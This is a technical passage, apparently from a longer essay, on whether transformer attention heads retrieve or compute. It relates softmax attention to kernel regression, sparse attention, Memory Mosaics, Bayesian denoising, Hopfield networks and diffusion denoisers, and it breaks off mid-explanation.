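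Two other results support this. In *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026), the thousand most common token types make up about two thirds of a large text sample but receive only 18 to 42% of the attention weight, almost entirely because of the sink. The sink also seems unnecessary. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) reports that GPT-2 keeps a large share of its attention on the marker that opens a text through most of its layers. After further training to make its attention sparse, the model gave the marker about zero attention from layer 5 onwards, and fewer heads were needed to explain how it copies text.

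### Why sharp heads blur as the text grows

Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2025), in *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)*, prove that every softmax head with access to the whole text must eventually spread its weight. They assume a fixed vocabulary, layers that are continuous functions, and a temperature above zero. The temperature is a number that divides the scores before softmax, so a lower temperature means greater sharpness. The proof uses the convex hull:

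1. A finite vocabulary supplies only finitely many different token vectors, so all of them lie within a bounded region.
2. The feedforward layers are continuous, so they turn vectors from one such region into vectors in another.
3. An attention layer's output stays inside the convex hull of its values, however many tokens there are.
4. Queries and keys are therefore bounded too, and so are their dot products. Some number $\Delta$ limits the difference between the highest and lowest scores, whatever the length of the text.
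5. With the temperature already included in the scores, no item can get more than $e^{\Delta}/n$ of the weight, which shrinks towards zero as $n$ grows.

This is consistent with the gap bound, under which a head can concentrate on one item among any number if the gap is large enough. The gap needed for a given sharpness grows with $\ln n$, but the largest gap a trained model can produce, $\Delta$, is fixed. A head can therefore give one item 99% of its weight only while $n-1$ is at most $e^{\Delta}/99$. Adding 1 to $\Delta$ multiplies this limit by about 2.7.

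The text length at which the limit matters depends on $\Delta$, the difference between a head's highest and lowest scores. Veličković and colleagues ran two of Google's Gemma models on a code file of about 4,000 tokens. $\Delta$ ranged from 2.28 to 14.78 in the 2B model, averaging 5.69, and from 0.09 to 32.74 in the 7B model, averaging 5.82. If these are the scores as softmax receives them, a head with a $\Delta$ of 5.69 could give no token in that file more than about 7% of its weight. That is much flatter than the LLaMA entropies suggest, although the two studies used different models, texts and methods. A head whose $\Delta$ never exceeded 14.78 could give one token 99% of its weight in texts of up to about 26,000 tokens. For a $\Delta$ of 32.74, the maximum length is over a trillion tokens, so the theorem has no practical effect on that head.

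Veličković and colleagues also trained a single attention head, with small networks before and after it, to report the class of the highest-ranked item in sets of 5 to 16 items. The model's accuracy was 98.6% with 16 items, 89.7% with 128, 53.8% with 1,024 and 12.4% with 16,384. Guessing among the ten classes would score 10%. Lowering the temperature when the entropy was high raised accuracy at 1,024 items to 57.7%, but they call this an ad hoc fix to which the theorem still applies.

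As the number of items grew, the head needed a larger gap in its scores to pick out one of them, and the items also became harder to tell apart. The ranks were random numbers between 0 and 1, so the best and second-best were typically about 0.06 apart among 16 items and 0.00006 apart among 16,384. A head that looks for one distinctive name in a long document faces only the first problem, so it might stay sharp in much longer inputs.

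An ordinary lookup table is as exact with a million rows as with ten. An attention head may look like an exact lookup partly because the prompt is short, so tests on short prompts do not show how it behaves on long ones. Setting a trained model's attention temperature to zero would make every head pick one item, but Veličković and colleagues argue that this would reduce accuracy, because on long inputs the wrong item sometimes has the highest score.

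### Replacing softmax with exact zeros

Other weighting rules can give irrelevant items no weight. Sparsemax subtracts a threshold from every score, replaces negative results with zero, and sets the threshold so that the remaining weights add up to 1. In the two-record store, multiplying the scores by 5 makes them 4 and 3. The sparsemax threshold is then 3, the weights are 1 and 0, and the output is exactly 2, where softmax gave 2.54. Sparsemax gives the best item all the weight whenever its score is at least 1 ahead of the next, however many items there are, because a threshold of $s_1-1$ then removes every other item. With softmax, the gap must grow with each extra item to keep the same weight on the best one.

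Santos, Gonçalves and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Attention as Compact Kernel Regression*, compared several such rules in a variant of the transformer. One was entmax, a family that lies between softmax and sparsemax. Another, top-k, applies softmax only to the few best matches. They also tried cutting off all scores below a fixed level. If every score falls below that level, the formula divides zero by zero, a case similar to looking up a key that isn't in an ordinary lookup table.

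In one test, models had to recall the items associated with several queries, at up to 64 times the length they had trained on. At 32 times the training length, a version of entmax averaged 61% accuracy, compared with 27% for softmax restricted to the 32 best matches. At 64 times, entmax averaged 25% and the restricted softmax 5%. Exact zeros in the attention weights slowed the decline but didn't prevent it. On sorting, the same version of entmax fell to 7% at four times the training length.

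The advantage was also smaller on ordinary text. When Santos and colleagues trained 12-layer models on simple children's stories, nearly all the rules, including softmax, predicted the text about equally well. They tested only models with fewer than a billion parameters, so larger models may behave differently. Still, changing the weighting rule can make an approximate copy exact while hardly affecting how well a model predicts stories. We may therefore learn little about what a whole model can do by checking whether its individual heads pass the identity test.

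### When the weights mislead

An attention head outputs a sum of values multiplied by their weights, so the weights alone don't show how much each token contributes. Suppose a head puts 0.9 of its weight on a token with the value 0.01 and 0.1 on a token with the value 5. The output is 0.509, and 98% of it comes from the second token, although someone looking only at the weights would conclude that the head had picked the first.

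The measures can also indicate averaging when a head's output comes from only one token. For example, a head that spreads its weight evenly over 100 tokens is a pure average by all three measures. But if 99 of the value vectors are zero and the other is $v$, the output is $v/100$, which points in the same direction as $v$ and contains nothing from the other tokens. Averaging usually loses information about the individual values, but here it only shrinks $v$, and a later layer can scale it back up.

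The effect is stronger when several heads and layers share a task. The blog post *Attention Weight Is Not Information Flow* describes a small transformer that had learned to read an address and return the bit stored there. Judged by its behaviour, the model performed an almost perfect lookup. Flipping the bit in the addressed cell flipped the output about 99.5% of the time, while flipping any other cell changed the output about 0.5% of the time.

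With a small memory, the attention weights showed the lookup clearly, because one layer collected the address and the next concentrated on the right cell. With a larger memory, the last token put hardly any extra weight on the right cell for most addresses. The next experiment ran the model with the bit flipped and restored the original internal vectors one position and layer at a time, to see which of them brought back the original answer. It showed that the bit travelled from its cell to the output over several layers. The data refuted two earlier guesses, first that one particular layer refined the lookup, and then that the heads divided the addresses among themselves.

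This is one person's experiment on a toy model, but the method does not depend on the model's size. To find out whether a head in a large language model passes on one token's content, one can change the tokens' value vectors one at a time and see whether the model's answer changes.

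## Attention as nearest-neighbour lookup and kernel regression

A head that averages fails the identity test, but it may still only blend stored entries. The rule test is whether the entries and a measure of similarity are enough to determine the output. Statisticians had methods that work this way long before transformers, and softmax attention has the same form as one of them, kernel regression.

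### From the nearest record to a weighted average

Suppose an estate agent has records of five flats:

| Size (m²) | 40 | 50 | 60 | 70 | 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price (thousand euros) | 200 | 250 | 300 | 350 | 400 |

The price is always 5,000 euros per square metre, but the agent hasn't noticed this and works only from the records. A 62 m² flat comes on the market, and the right price is 310,000 euros.

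The simplest method copies the price of the nearest neighbour, the 60 m² flat, which is 300. Averaging the two nearest flats (60 and 70 m²) gives 325, and averaging the three nearest gives 300. Shalizi, who explains attention through the same steps, points out that a plain average ignores how close each record is. The 70 m² flat is four times as far from 62 as the 60 m² flat, but both count equally in the average.

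E. A. Nadaraya and Geoffrey Watson, working independently, each published a remedy in 1964. They weighted every record by a kernel, a function $K$ that measures how similar two inputs are:

$$\hat y(x)=\sum_i\frac{K(x_i,x)}{\sum_j K(x_j,x)}\,y_i$$

This is the Nadaraya-Watson estimator, or kernel regression. A common choice of kernel is the Gaussian, $K(x_i,x)=e^{-\|x_i-x\|^2/2h^2}$, which is 1 when the inputs are identical and falls towards 0 as they move apart. The bandwidth $h$ sets how fast it falls. With a bandwidth of 10 m², the five flats get weights of 0.04, 0.20, 0.40, 0.29 and 0.08, and the estimate is 309.2.

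Now replace the new input with a query, the stored inputs with keys and the stored outputs with values, and use the kernel

$$K(k_i,q)=e^{q\cdot k_i/\sqrt{d_k}}.$$

The kernel regression formula becomes softmax attention. Shalizi credits *Transformer Dissection* (Tsai, Bai and colleagues, 2019) with the first published statement of this. Santos and colleagues show that when queries and keys all have length 1, giving equal weight to the $k$ highest-scoring items is the same as averaging the $k$ nearest neighbours. Sparsemax corresponds to a kernel that reaches exactly zero at a certain distance, with a bandwidth that adjusts to each query.

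A softmax head therefore passes the rule test, but so would a huge range of other weighted averages, because Tsai and colleagues allow the kernel to be any non-negative function of the query and the stored item. Their definition does require the ratio between the weights of two items to depend only on the query and those two keys, as it does in softmax, where $\alpha_i/\alpha_j=e^{s_i-s_j}$. Adding a third token to the text can shrink both weights, but it cannot change their ratio.

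### When the highest score is not the nearest key

Shalizi requires that a kernel be largest when its two inputs are equal. The dot product doesn't guarantee this, because a long key can score higher than a key identical to the query. A standard identity shows how far attention differs from Gaussian kernel regression:

$$\|q-k_i\|^2=\|q\|^2-2\,q\cdot k_i+\|k_i\|^2$$

Solving for the dot product, dividing by $\sqrt{d_k}$ and exponentiating gives

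$$e^{q\cdot k_i/\sqrt{d_k}}=e^{\|q\|^2/2\sqrt{d_k}}\;\times\;e^{\|k_i\|^2/2\sqrt{d_k}}\;\times\;e^{-\|q-k_i\|^2/2\sqrt{d_k}}.$$

The factor containing only the query is the same for every item, so it cancels when softmax divides by the total. This leaves a Gaussian similarity multiplied by a factor that grows with the length of the key. If all keys are equally long, that factor also cancels, and attention is exactly Gaussian kernel regression. *DiScoFormer* (Ilin, Sushko and Krishna, 2026) proves a general version for arbitrary queries and keys.

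Suppose the query is (1, 0) and there are two records, one with key (1, 0) and value 2, the other with key (3, 1) and value 4. This example omits the division by $\sqrt{d_k}$ to keep the numbers simple.

| | Key (1, 0) | Key (3, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from the query | 0 | 2.24 |
| Dot product | 1 | 3 |
| Gaussian similarity | 1 | 0.082 |
| Key-length factor | 1.65 | 148 |
| Weight with the Gaussian kernel | 0.92 | 0.08 |
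| Weight with softmax attention | 0.12 | 0.88 |

Gaussian kernel regression returns 2.15, close to the value stored under the matching key, while attention returns 3.76. The key-length factor is 148 for the second record and 1.65 for the first, which has the same effect as storing about 90 copies of the second record for every copy of the first.

A model could remove this effect by giving each key an extra component equal to minus half its squared length, and each query a 1 in the same position. The scores become 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 and 3 − 5 = −2, and softmax then gives the Gaussian weights. Ilin and colleagues prove that a single head can reproduce Gaussian weights exactly when each token carries its squared length as an additional number.

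Whether an attention head looks up the nearest key can also depend on an arbitrary choice of scale. The output depends on the queries and keys only through their dot products, so doubling every query and halving every key leaves it unchanged. In the example, the query becomes (2, 0) and the keys become (0.5, 0) and (1.5, 0.5). The dot products are still 1 and 3, but the distances are 1.5 and 0.71, so the second key is now nearer. Shalizi similarly points out that many different pairs of learned matrices give exactly the same predictions. When all keys are equally long, the highest score belongs to the nearest key at any scale.

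### Bandwidth and the edge of the data

In the last factor of the decomposition, $\sqrt{d_k}$ takes the place of $h^2$ in the Gaussian kernel. The bandwidth of standard attention is therefore $d_k^{1/4}$, as Santos and colleagues note, or about 2.8 when $d_k$ is 64. Training doesn't change the bandwidth, but it can move the keys further apart, which has the same effect as narrowing it.

The records of flats show what bandwidth does. The true price of a 40 m² flat is 200, which is also the stored price of the smallest flat:

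| Bandwidth (m²) | Estimate for 40 m² | Estimate for 60 m² |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 200.2 | 300 |
| 5 | 206.0 | 300 |
| 10 | 226.0 | 300 |
| 20 | 261.2 | 300 |
| 100 | 298.0 | 300 |

Kernel regression with a narrow bandwidth is nearest-neighbour lookup, while a wide bandwidth gives every query nearly the same answer, the overall mean of 300. Similarly, sharpening the attention weights moves a head towards nearest-neighbour lookup, and flattening them moves it towards the overall mean.

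The estimate for 60 m² is right at every bandwidth because the effects of the flats above and below it cancel. At 40 m² all the other flats are larger, so averaging can only raise the estimate, and at 80 m² it can only lower it. This edge bias occurs because a weighted average reaches the edge of the convex hull only by putting all its weight there.

More data doesn't fix this if the bandwidth stays the same. Suppose the agent has 41 records, one for every whole number of square metres from 40 to 80. With a bandwidth of 10, the estimate for 40 m² rises from 226 to 238, because there are now more flats just above 40 to raise it. With a bandwidth of 2, the 41 records give 206.5. Extra records help because they let the agent narrow the bandwidth without running out of neighbours.

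When prices vary at random, a very narrow bandwidth is also a mistake, because the estimate then depends on the random variation in one or two sales. Györfi (2013), in *Nonparametric Statistics*, shows this with 200 simulated data points. He divided the range of inputs into cells and predicted the average within each, so the cell width served as the bandwidth. The squared error was 0.0036 with cells 0.1 wide. It was 0.062 with cells 0.03 wide, which gave an erratic curve, and 0.013 with cells 0.5 wide, which flattened the real curve.

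### Keeping the examples and estimating a function

Kernel regression can reasonably be called retrieval. It stores every example instead of fitting a formula, and uses all of them to answer each query. Deleting an example removes its influence completely. Kernel regression also looks like a table by the length criterion of *Ruling out lookup tables*, because its store grows with every example.

Statisticians, however, think of it as a way of estimating a function. The target is the regression function $m(x)=E[Y\mid X=x]$, the expected output for a given input. Györfi shows why this is the thing to aim at. For any prediction rule $f$, the average squared error splits into two parts:

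$$E|f(X)-Y|^2=E|f(X)-m(X)|^2+E|m(X)-Y|^2$$

The last term measures how much outputs vary for the same input, and it does not depend on $f$. The other term is smallest when $f=m$, so no rule can have a lower average squared error than the regression function.

Statisticians call an estimator consistent if its error shrinks to zero as the number of examples grows. Devroye and Wagner (1980), in *Distribution-Free Consistency Results in Nonparametric Discrimination and Regression Function Estimation*, proved this for kernel regression under two conditions on the bandwidth $h_n$ used with $n$ examples in $d$ dimensions:

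$$h_n\to0\qquad\text{and}\qquad n\,h_n^d\to\infty$$

The bandwidth must shrink, so that the average draws on ever closer examples, but slowly enough that the number of examples within reach keeps growing. The theorem assumes a bounded kernel that is zero beyond some distance and outputs with a finite average size. It places no other restriction on how inputs and outputs are related. These bandwidth conditions cannot be relaxed within the usual method of proof because, according to *Stone's theorem for distributional regression in Wasserstein distance* (2023), a large class of kernels satisfies the standard requirements for consistency if and only if both conditions hold.

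Devroye and Wagner's result doesn't cover the Gaussian kernel, the case that matches softmax, because that kernel is never exactly zero. *Strong Universal Consistency of Smooth Kernel Regression Estimates* (Walk, 2005) covers it for the usual bandwidth sequences and outputs whose square has a finite average.

These theorems are weaker support for the computation reading than they might appear. A table that copies the nearest entry can also reach any desired accuracy if its entries are dense enough, as the sine table showed. Averaging has an advantage over copying when the stored outputs are noisy. Suppose flats of the same size sell for either 20,000 euros above or 20,000 euros below the typical price, depending on the buyer. The nearest record then misses the typical price by about 20,000 euros, however many records there are. An average over more and more nearby flats approaches the typical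 price, which may not be the price of any flat in the records.

*On the strong universal consistency of nearest neighbor regression function estimates* (1994) gives the condition for an average of $k$ nearest neighbours to be consistent as $k\to\infty$ and $k/n\to0$. The number of neighbours must grow without limit while becoming a vanishing share of the data. Copying one neighbour doesn't satisfy this condition because $k$ stays at 1.

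The method stores individual sales, as in the retrieval reading, but it estimates the typical price from them, as in the computation reading. Estimating that price from noisy sales takes more than finding a record, but the computation is still modest because it doesn't require an explanation of why larger flats cost more.

Convergence can also be extremely slow. A common rule makes the bandwidth proportional to $n^{-1/(d+4)}$. Halving the bandwidth then takes 32 times as many examples in one dimension and $2^{68}$ (about $3\times10^{20}$) times as many in 64 dimensions. Györfi adds that no estimator has a guaranteed rate of convergence for every relationship between inputs and outputs.

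The theorems also don't apply directly to an attention head. They assume independent examples, while the tokens of a text depend heavily on one another. They also require the bandwidth to shrink as the number of examples grows, but a standard head uses the same bandwidth for a prompt of ten tokens and a prompt of ten thousand. The blurring of heads on long texts is what a statistician would expect from a fixed bandwidth.

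It isn't obvious what function a head would be estimating. The agent's records pair a flat's size with its price, which is a separate fact. In self-attention, as Shalizi notes, the key and the value are both linear transformations of the same vector. The stored values therefore include no independently observed outcomes unless earlier layers have put them there.

### Where attention departs from the textbook method

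Some differences between attention and textbook kernel regression make no difference to whether it retrieves or computes. One is that a head multiplies each stored vector $x_i$ by a learned matrix $W$ to get its value. Because the operation is linear,

$$\sum_i\alpha_i\,(Wx_i)=W\sum_i\alpha_i x_i,$$

so transforming the vectors before averaging gives the same result as averaging first and transforming afterwards. A head that copies one item copies a translated version of it, much as a program might convert a stored price from euros to pounds.

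The asymmetry of the similarity measure probably matters little too. A textbook kernel is symmetric, but an attention head uses different matrices for queries and keys, so the weight that token A gives token B can differ from the weight B gives A. A token may even give most of its weight to tokens unlike itself. In 2019, Tsai and colleagues found that models with symmetric kernels performed about as well as those with asymmetric ones at translation and at predicting text, though their models were smaller than today's.

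It matters much more that the model learns the similarity measure. Suppose the agent's records also include the colour of each front door, coded as a number from 0 to 100. A Gaussian kernel that treats size and colour alike might count a 62 m² flat with a red door as closer to an 80 m² flat with a red door than to a 60 m² flat with a green one. A learned matrix can scale the colour to zero before the distance is computed. The knowledge that door colour doesn't affect a flat's price would then be in the matrix, not in any of the records.

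Learning a kernel is an established technique in statistics, so attention can have a learned kernel and still be kernel regression. But a learned kernel makes passing the rule test less informative, especially in later layers, where the vectors being compared have already gone through a lot of processing that isn't smoothing.

A learned similarity measure can also stop tracking similarity. Ilin and colleagues trained a small transformer, with about 800,000 parameters, to estimate a probability distribution from a sample of points. In its first layer, the attention weights closely matched those of a Gaussian kernel only when averaged over the eight heads. Three heads favoured points at close or middle range, and four favoured points in particular directions. The remaining head attended mainly to distant points, the opposite of what the nearest-neighbour picture would predict.

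Unlike the agent's records, a head's keys and values also change with every prompt. This matters for the provenance test but not for the averaging step. A language model that searches a large fixed store of text for nearest neighbours is closer to the agent's method in this respect.

### Memory Mosaics

If attention works because it is kernel regression, a network built from explicit kernel regressions should do about as well as a transformer. Zhang, Nolte and colleagues (2024) built such networks in *Memory Mosaics*. Each contains many memory units that start empty and store key-value pairs as the network reads a text. Santos and colleagues, who used the design for their own experiments, point out that it implements the Nadaraya-Watson estimator explicitly, unlike ordinary transformers.

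In a Memory Mosaic, each unit's key summarises the most recent tokens and is scaled to length 1. The value also includes information from the next token, so the unit can store the pair only after that token arrives. To make a prediction, the unit compares the current key with all earlier keys and returns a Gaussian-weighted average of their values. In effect, it estimates what comes next from what followed similar passages earlier in the same text. After processing "Mrs Dalloway" once, a unit can predict "Dalloway" the next time "Mrs" appears. A Memory Mosaic can do this with one layer, whereas a transformer needs at least two attention layers.

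This design is closer to textbook kernel regression in several ways. The same vector serves as key and query, so the similarity is symmetric, and the keys have equal length, so the attention weights exactly match those of a Gaussian kernel. The values contain what happened next, which the keys don't, so there is a nontrivial function to estimate. The network still learns how to compute the keys and values.

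Zhang and colleagues illustrate the design with a planet that has three moons. One astronomer keeps a single table of the positions of all three and predicts by finding a past day with the same arrangement. Another keeps a separate table for each moon. If the moons take 4, 5 and 7 days to orbit, the single table takes 140 days to complete, the least common multiple, while the separate tables take 7.

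They then trained two networks with 54 parameters each on such sequences. With one memory unit, the predictions became accurate only after the whole system had repeated. With three units, the error dropped each time another moon completed its orbit, and predictions were accurate once the slowest had done so. From then on, the network correctly predicted arrangements of moons that had not yet appeared in the sequence. Each unit was still matching and averaging stored positions, but the network could go beyond the stored arrangements because it had divided the problem into three parts. It learned this division without being given the number of moons.

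Zhang and colleagues compared Memory Mosaics with transformers the size of GPT-2 small, training both on simple children's stories. The Memory Mosaics predicted text slightly better when the networks were shallow and equally well when they were deep, even though the researchers had tuned the training settings for the transformers. When the same models were tested on Simple English Wikipedia, which is quite unlike the stories, the Memory Mosaic did better than the transformer after about 50 tokens.

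Zhang and Bottou (2025), in *Memory Mosaics at scale*, enlarged the design to 9.9 billion parameters and compared it with an 8.8-billion-parameter transformer, training both on a trillion tokens. They also made the bandwidth shrink as the number of stored items grows, at a rate learned in training. *Memory Mosaics* had cited the convergence of kernel regression for a bandwidth $h_n$ proportional to $n^{-1/4}$, but this bandwidth satisfies the convergence condition $n\,h_n^d\to\infty$ only in fewer than four dimensions.

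| Test | Transformer | Memory Mosaic |
|---|---|---|
| Average of 19 language benchmarks | 52.2 | 52.2 |
| GSM8K, school mathematics problems | 32.4 | 27.4 |
| Questions about one of many documents, 32,000 tokens | 41.1 | 53.4 |

A transformer trained on eight trillion tokens reached only 46.9 on the document questions. Zhang and Bottou also gave the models labelled examples in the prompt and asked them to classify new cases. The Memory Mosaic did better by more than 10%, and it kept improving with more examples while the transformer's accuracy often fell. Zhang and Bottou trained both kinds of model themselves. However, the longer-trained transformer differed slightly in design, and 8.8 billion parameters is small by current standards. They report that the Memory Mosaic keeps its advantage when the parameters or the computation are matched.

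These results are good evidence that a language model doesn't need asymmetric similarity or keys of varying length, and that explicit kernel regression can replace attention. But a transformer also has feedforward networks, which process each token's vector separately, so replacing attention doesn't reduce the whole model to kernel regression. The original Memory Mosaics replaced these networks with "persistent" memory units, which are also kernel regressions, but over a fixed set of keys and values set during training. These entries don't have to correspond to training examples. For the larger version, Zhang and Bottou used ordinary two-layer networks again because they are faster to run.

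They also removed the long-term memory units, which handle all but the most recent part of the text, from the trained model. On 13 of the 19 benchmarks the average score fell only from 56.8 to 56.6, so answering those questions relied on the feedforward networks and on memory of the last few hundred tokens. The other six benchmarks and the document questions needed the long-term units. Kernel regression over the prompt therefore accounts for much of what the model does with new information, but much less of what it learned in training.

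## When an average is a better answer than any stored item

Kernel regression averages the sale prices of several flats because individual prices are noisy. Averaging can also help when the stored items are exact and only the query is noisy.

### A noisy signal

Suppose a transmitter sends −1 or +1 with equal probability, and the line adds noise with mean 0 and variance 1. The receiver reads 0.5. The store holds the two possible signals, so a nearest-neighbour lookup returns +1.

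Bayes' rule gives the probability of each signal. With Gaussian noise, the chance of reading $y$ when the signal is $x$ is proportional to $e^{-(y-x)^2/2}$. Because −1 and +1 are equally far from zero, these Gaussian weights reduce to dot-product weights, as they do for keys of equal length:

$$P(x\mid y)=\frac{e^{xy}}{e^{y}+e^{-y}}.$$

This is the softmax formula, with −1 and +1 as the keys and the reading as the query. The scores are 0.5 for +1 and −0.5 for −1, which give weights of 0.73 and 0.27. If the values are also +1 and −1, the output is 0.73 − 0.27 = 0.46. Each weight is the probability that the transmitter sent that signal, so the output is the mean of the signal given the reading.

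No answer has a lower expected squared error than 0.46. By the decomposition Györfi uses for the regression function, an answer's expected error is the variance of the signal given the reading, plus the squared distance between the answer and 0.46. The variance is $1-0.46^2=0.79$, whatever the answer. The squared distance is zero for 0.46 and 0.29 for +1, so their expected errors are 0.79 and 1.08. Averaged over all possible readings, the error is about 0.45 for the blend, 0.63 for the nearest signal and 1.00 for repeating the reading unchanged.

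The store contains only −1 and +1, so the average of 0.46 is an inference that neither item contains. The average also preserves the strength of the evidence, since adding 1 and halving the result gives the probability of +1, which is 0.73. An answer of +1 would be the same whether that probability was 51% or 99%.

This calculation passes the rule test, because the entries and the similarity measure determine the output. It is also exactly what a statistician would do with the reading, so a system that "only blends" stored entries may still be drawing the best available inference from them. What the system knows about the noise is in the scale of the scores. If the noise has variance $\sigma^2$, the scores become $xy/\sigma^2$, which gives the following results for a reading of 0.5:

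| Noise variance | Weight on +1 | Blend | Expected squared error of the blend | Expected squared error of +1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.99995 | 0.9999 | 0.0002 | 0.0002 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.46 | 0.79 | 1.08 |
| 10 | 0.52 | 0.05 | 1.00 | 1.90 |

As the line goes from nearly noiseless to very noisy, the best answer shifts from almost a lookup to something close to the plain average. A head with sharp weights and a head with flat weights could therefore be following the same rule under different amounts of noise.

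An attention head follows Bayes' rule only if the scale of its scores matches the noise and the store reflects how common each signal is. If the transmitter sends +1 three times as often as −1, the store must hold three copies of +1 for each −1. Keys of unequal length also change the result, because the key-length factor weights long keys as if they were more common.

### Attention as a step downhill

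The retrieval reading has its own mathematical tradition, the study of associative memory, which recovers a stored item from a damaged version of it, such as a face from a blurred photograph. The best-known model is the Hopfield network of 1982. It assigns an energy to every possible state, which we can picture as the height of a landscape, and the stored items shape the valleys. The network starts at the query and moves downhill until it comes to rest.

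Ramsauer and colleagues found an energy for which the downhill step is softmax attention. With stored items $x_1,\dots,x_N$ and current state $\xi$, it is

$$E(\xi)=\tfrac12\,\xi\cdot\xi-\frac1\beta\ln\sum_i e^{\beta x_i\cdot\xi}+\text{constant},$$

where $\beta$ multiplies the scores and so sets the sharpness. The slope of this landscape at $\xi$ is

$$\nabla E(\xi)=\xi-\sum_i\alpha_i x_i,\qquad \alpha=\text{softmax}(\beta x_1\cdot\xi,\dots,\beta x_N\cdot\xi).$$

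Subtracting the slope from $\xi$ gives the update

$$\xi^{\text{new}}=\sum_i\alpha_i x_i,$$

so a single downhill step of size 1 lands on the attention output. Setting $\beta=1/\sqrt{d_k}$ and adding the learned matrices gives the transformer's formula.

Ramsauer and colleagues proved that repeated updates make the energy converge to that of a resting point. They describe three kinds of resting point, which lie near a single stored item, near the average of a group of similar items, or near the average of all the items. They use this distinction to classify BERT heads. If an item is well separated from the others, one update usually gets very close to its resting point. In this account, attention retrieves such an item in a single step and averages items that are too close together to tell apart.

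The two-signal example fits this picture, but there the best answer isn't a resting point. With $\beta=1$, which matches a noise variance of 1, the landscape has a single valley at 0. Starting from 0.5, the first step gives 0.46, the second 0.43 and the fiftieth 0.16. Every reading eventually drifts to 0, so the final answer no longer depends on what the receiver heard. With $\beta=2$, which matches a variance of 0.5, there are two valleys at about −0.96 and +0.96, and every positive reading ends up in the second. The table gives the answers for a reading of 0.5, with the expected squared error in brackets:

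| Noise variance | One step | Repeated steps | Picking +1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.76 (0.42) | 0.96 (0.46) | 1 (0.48) |
| 1 | 0.46 (0.79) | 0 (1.00) | 1 (1.08) |

*Attention Approximates Sparse Distributed Memory* (Bricken and Pehlevan, 2021) derives much the same operation from another model of memory, which Pentti Kanerva published in 1988 to find the best match for a query. Each pattern is a string of zeros and ones, and the memory copies it into many simulated neurons near its address. Reading from the neurons near a query gives an average of the stored patterns, in which closer patterns count for more because they share more neurons with the query. The weights fall off almost exponentially with distance, so they approximate softmax when the vectors all have the same length and the softmax has the right sharpness.

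In Kanerva's model, a final step rounds each component of the average to 0 or 1. If full convergence is needed, the memory can read again from the result. Bricken and Pehlevan also found that the sharpness translation models learned in training lay between the settings that suit Kanerva's memory best for different purposes, including coping with noisy queries and storing as many patterns as possible. Noisy queries call for flatter weights, as in the two-signal example.

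### Denoising from a prompt

Smart, Bietti and Sengupta (2025), in *In-context denoising with one-layer transformers*, tested whether a trained attention head computes this kind of average. Each prompt contained clean points drawn from some distribution, followed by another point from the same distribution with Gaussian noise added. The model had to remove the noise from the last point. It could not copy the answer, because the clean version of that point was not in the prompt.

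There were three tasks, and every prompt used a newly chosen distribution:

- **Flat surfaces.** The points lie in a random subspace, which is a flat surface through the origin with fewer dimensions than the space around it.
- **Spheres.** The points lie on a sphere centred on the origin, inside a random subspace.
- **Clusters.** The points gather tightly around several centres, which are all at the same distance from the origin.

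Smart and colleagues worked out the optimal predictor for each task, which is the mean of the clean point given the noisy one when the distribution is known. For flat surfaces, this predictor projects the noisy point onto the surface and then shrinks it towards the origin. In their experiment, the points had 16 dimensions and the surface had 8. The variance was 2 for the clean points and 1 for the noise, so the shrinking factor is $2/(2+1)=2/3$. The expected squared error is 16 for returning the noisy point unchanged, 8 for projecting it, and 5.33 for projecting and shrinking it.

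For spheres, the optimal answer points in the same direction as the projected query but lies inside the sphere. It gets closer to the surface as the projected query gets longer or the noise gets weaker. For clusters with no spread, the optimal answer is a softmax average of the centres, weighted by how common each cluster is. With one-dimensional centres at −1 and +1, this is the formula from the two-signal example. If the clusters have some spread, the optimal answer also includes a fraction of the noisy point. That fraction was one sixth in the experiment, where the variance was 0.02 within each cluster and 0.1 for the noise.

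The model was a single attention head with two learned 16-by-16 matrices, one for comparing the noisy point with the clean points and one for transforming the average. Smart and colleagues trained it from random weights on 800 prompts with 500 clean points each, and repeated the training six times. On all three tasks, both matrices came out close to multiples of the identity matrix, which only rescale a vector. The head had therefore learned to compare the noisy point directly with the clean points and take an average of the clean points.

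The head's error came close to the optimum on flat surfaces and spheres. On flat surfaces, it did this by flattening its softmax weights until it behaved like linear attention. On clusters, the head multiplied the scores by about 5.1, while the formula for clusters with no spread gives 10. Smart and colleagues found that many pairs of scales give nearly the same error, and that the learned pair lies in the same low-error region as the theoretical one.

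They also proved that for clean points at a fixed distance from the origin, the softmax average converges to the optimal answer as the prompt grows, provided the head scales its scores by $1/\sigma^2$, where $\sigma^2$ is the noise variance. The head learns the noise level in training, and the points in the prompt stand in for the unknown distribution. A version trained on 8-dimensional surfaces also worked on surfaces of other dimensions, with slightly lower accuracy, when the prompt was long enough.

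Smart and colleagues then showed that the trained head takes one downhill step on an energy landscape like that of Ramsauer and colleagues, with the prompt's points as the stored items. This single step gives a better answer than either retrieving one of those points exactly or settling into a valley between them. They illustrated this with 20 points on a circle of radius 1 and noise of variance 10. After one step, the answer still depended on the query, but after 50 steps it could end in a distant valley that had little to do with the query.

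This is an unusually favourable setting. The researchers chose tasks that a single head can solve, and they trained and scored the head on squared error, which a mean minimises by definition. The noise in the circle example was also very strong, and in the two-signal table repeated steps do much less harm when the noise is weaker. Still, the experiment shows that ordinary training can lead a head to compute an average because the average is the best estimate, not merely because the head fails to pick sharply enough. It does not show how often heads in language models do this.

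### Averages of training images

Diffusion models, which generate images, use the same average repeatedly. They are trained to remove random noise that has been added to images. To generate an image, they start from pure noise and remove a little at a time.

Training uses squared error, so there is a best possible denoiser. *Elucidating the Design Space of Diffusion-Based Generative Models* (2022) derives it for a finite set of training images $y_1,\dots,y_n$:

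$$D(x;\sigma)=\frac{\sum_i e^{-\|x-y_i\|^2/2\sigma^2}\,y_i}{\sum_i e^{-\|x-y_i\|^2/2\sigma^2}}$$

Here $x$ is the noisy image and $\sigma$ is the noise level. This is kernel regression with the training images as both keys and values, and $\sigma$ as the bandwidth. The result often looks like a blur of many training images, but it has the lowest expected squared error. Ambrogioni (2023), in *In search of dispersed memories*, connects this to associative memory by showing that the energy of a diffusion model trained on separate patterns approaches that of a modern Hopfield network. He treats recall and creation as parts of one continuum.

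Generating an image repeats the step, as in a Hopfield network, but lowers the noise level each time, which sharpens the weights. The two-signal example shows the effect. Suppose the generator halves $\sigma$ twice and then sets it to zero. Halving the noise level moves the current value halfway to the average, and the last step moves it all the way:

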